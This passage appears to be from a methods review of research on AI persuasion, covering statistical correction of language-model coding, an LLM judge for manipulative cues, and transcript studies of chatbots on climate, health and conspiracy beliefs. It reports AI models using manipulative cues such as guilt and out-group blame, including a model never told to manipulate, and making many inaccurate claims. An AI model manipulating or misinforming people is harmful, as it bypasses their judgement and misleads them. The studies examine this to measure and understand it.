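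Hiding the person's replies and the assigned arm from the coder would prevent much of this. Researchers can also correct the scores afterwards. In 2023, Naoki Egami and colleagues proposed a method called design-based supervised learning, in which people hand-code a random sample of the texts and a model codes all of them. Write M<sub>i</sub> for the model's code for conversation *i*, H<sub>i</sub> for the human code, and π<sub>i</sub> for the probability of choosing that conversation for hand-coding. R<sub>i</sub> is 1 if a human coded it and 0 otherwise. The corrected score is

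$$\tilde{M}_i = M_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\,(H_i - M_i)$$

Conversations that no human coded keep the model's score. If humans code one conversation in ten, each model error they find is counted ten times to account for similar errors in the conversations they didn't check. On average, this removes the model's bias, whatever caused it.

In the example, suppose there are 1,000 conversations that persuaded people and 1,000 that didn't, and humans code 100 of each. They should find about 10 false acknowledgements in the persuasive sample, which lowers that group's estimate from 60% to 50%, and about 10 missed ones in the unpersuasive sample, which raises that group's estimate from 40% to 50%. This removes the false difference between the groups. The margin of error on the difference is about 9 points, compared with about 14 using only the 200 hand-coded conversations.

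The correction works only if every conversation had some chance of being hand-coded. The 198 messages in the *Levers* validation can't correct the counts for Grok-3, since none of Grok-3's messages could have been chosen. The correction also assumes the human codes are correct, and it doesn't account for receptive people drawing different replies from the AI.

Without a correction, the result can depend on which model does the coding. In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Joachim Baumann and colleagues repeated 37 coding tasks from published social science studies with 18 language models, then used the codes to test more than 2,000 hypotheses. Codes from the best models led to the wrong conclusion for about a third of the hypotheses, and codes from small models did so for about half. A researcher who tries several models or prompts and reports the one that gives a clear result could find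 support for almost any strategy.

### Do manipulative cues go with changes of mind?

Akbulut and colleagues used a language model as the coder, or "judge", to look for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt, false promises and blaming an out-group. An appeal to fear counted only if the AI in the conversation exaggerated a real danger or made one up.

The judge agreed with experts on 94.8% of clear examples. On a harder set, built from replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged and containing no obvious negatives, it agreed with human coders only 57.3% of the time. The humans also disagreed with each other. On a small sample of the hard cases, agreement (where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement) was 0.15 between experts and the judge, and −0.046 between experts and laypeople. Akbulut and colleagues see this as a sign that the judge is closer to the experts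 than ordinary people are. But 0.15 is barely better than chance, so for borderline replies there may be no settled human answer for a statistical correction to use as its target.

The comparison between the two randomised versions of the model depends less on such cases, because the gap in cues was large. The table covers the policy conversations, the only ones the judge coded.

| | Told to use manipulative cues | Given the same goal only | Information cards |
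|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with at least one cue | 30.3% | 8.8% | – |
| Strengthened their belief | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Switched sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Agreed to sign a petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Agreed to donate | 15% | 15% | 12% |

The margins of error for the differences between the two versions range from about 3 points for donations to 6 for switching sides, so the cues could still have had a modest effect.

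The ratio of cues between the two versions is also smaller if we count conversations instead of replies, at a little over two compared with more than three. Each conversation had at least five replies. If cues occurred independently in each reply, 84% of five-reply conversations with the manipulative version would contain at least one, compared with 37% for the other version. If a single appeal to fear has most of the effect of ten, the instruction changed people's exposure by less than the first row suggests.

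The results were different for health supplements, where 55% of people who initially preferred the other supplement switched after talking with the manipulative version, compared with 41% for the version that had only the goal. The cues might explain that gap, but the judge didn't code the health conversations, so nobody knows how often either version used them. People also rated the manipulative version as more knowledgeable (3.3 out of 5, compared with 2.8), which suggests that the instruction changed more than the cues.

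Akbulut and colleagues then correlated individual cues with the outcomes. They found more belief change when the model blamed an out-group or cast doubt on the people and institutions around someone, and less when it appealed to fear or guilt. They present these correlations as exploratory and didn't correct for testing many at once. Appeals to fear may put people off, or the model may use them after gentler arguments have failed, in which case resistance causes the appeals. Similarly, someone who already distrusts the news may invite the AI to criticise it and then agree with the criticism.

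### Reading the logs of ordinary conversations

Some researchers code conversations in which nobody varied the AI's behaviour. In *Countering climate misinformation with large language models*, Wang (2026) had US adults use ChatGPT to evaluate climate claims. Language-model classifiers scored ChatGPT's answers for features such as positive tone, formality, citing authorities and richness of meaning.

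Differences between people explained most of the variation in how credible they found the claims and the answers. People who accepted the scientific consensus, followed climate change, already knew ChatGPT or were younger gave higher ratings. After Wang adjusted for these traits, positive and semantically rich answers were still associated with higher credibility, and answers that cited authorities were associated with slightly less extreme attitudes. But the adjustment covers only the traits in the survey. Someone who writes a curious, friendly question may have been readier to believe the answer from the start, and may also get a warmer and fuller answer than someone who writes a hostile one.

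*Human–Generative AI Interactions and Their Effects on Beliefs About Health Issues* shows another limit of such logs. Students talked with ChatGPT about flu vaccination and climate change, and the researchers coded 149 transcripts on each issue for five kinds of appeal. Misconceptions about flu vaccination fell from 2.93 to 2.43 on average, while those about climate change stayed at 2.20. Empathy appeared in 52% of the flu conversations and only 6% of the climate ones, but we can't tell whether it explains the different results. Appeals to verification were also far more common in the flu conversations, appeals to consensus were far less common, and the students started with fewer misconceptions about climate change. Appeals to coherence appeared in every transcript, so we can't use these logs to estimate how much they contributed, if at all.

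*A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) instead draws on a close reading of transcripts from the 2024 conspiracy study, whose chatbot is known as DebunkBot. It focuses on the people the chatbot failed to persuade. Some attributed bad human qualities to the AI, such as gullibility. One told the chatbot that it took anything written down as the truth, and another wouldn't accept official government sources as proof of openness. Others refused to argue with a machine at all.

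Wang's method scores every answer and can estimate how strongly each score correlates with credibility, but only for features on the list. The close reading has no such numbers, but it found a reaction that a list of the AI's strategies would have missed, since it appears in what the people wrote. Neither method shows causation. Someone may resist the AI because they think it is gullible, or may call it gullible because they have already decided not to believe it. It would help to know how often people who did change their minds said the same things.

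Wardle and colleagues argue that randomised trials can't control the conversation itself, which is the central variable in these studies. They are right that two people in the same arm can receive very different treatments, but random assignment still gives the average effect of the prompt, which reading the transcripts can't. They don't propose abandoning trials. They recommend that researchers publish the full prompts and model versions, and register the sampling and coding procedures in advance so that the results can't influence the choice. These practices would improve both trials and transcript studies.

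### From codes to new experiments

Researchers could follow up the complaint about government sources with a randomised experiment. An AI could make the same true claims to everyone, each confirmed by both an official body and an independent group. It would attribute them to the official body for half of the people and to the independent group for the rest. If distrust of official sources causes resistance, people given the independent source should change their minds more. The transcripts can't show whether this is true, but researchers might not have thought to test it without them.

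Coding is also the most direct way to check whether a model followed its instructions. The DebunkBot prompt asked for a conversation that would let people reflect on their beliefs, but didn't mention motivational interviewing. Wardle and colleagues found that the model often used methods from that technique anyway, such as open questions, affirmation and summaries of what the person had said. Someone who had read only the prompt might have expected a plain list of rebuttals.

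Random assignment lets researchers estimate causal effects on a coded feature when that feature is the outcome of an experiment instead of the suspected cause. Hackenburg and colleagues randomised the prompt, so they could estimate its effect on accuracy as well as on opinion. With the information prompt, 62% of the claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% with the other prompts. Fine-tuning the Llama models raised the share of accurate claims by 4.89 percentage points, and reward modelling lowered it by 2.22. These estimates still depend on the coder making the same kinds of errors in every arm, and on conversations without claims having little effect on the results.

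Such counts measure a harm that occurs whether or not anyone is persuaded. In the most persuasive conditions in *Levers*, the AI made 22.1 claims per conversation and 29.7% of them were inaccurate. That is six or seven inaccurate claims per person, compared with about one in the average conversation. Akbulut and colleagues similarly argue for counting manipulative cues because trying to bypass someone's judgement wrongs that person even when it fails. By that standard, the cues from the model that had only been given a goal matter in themselves, because nobody had told it to manipulate.
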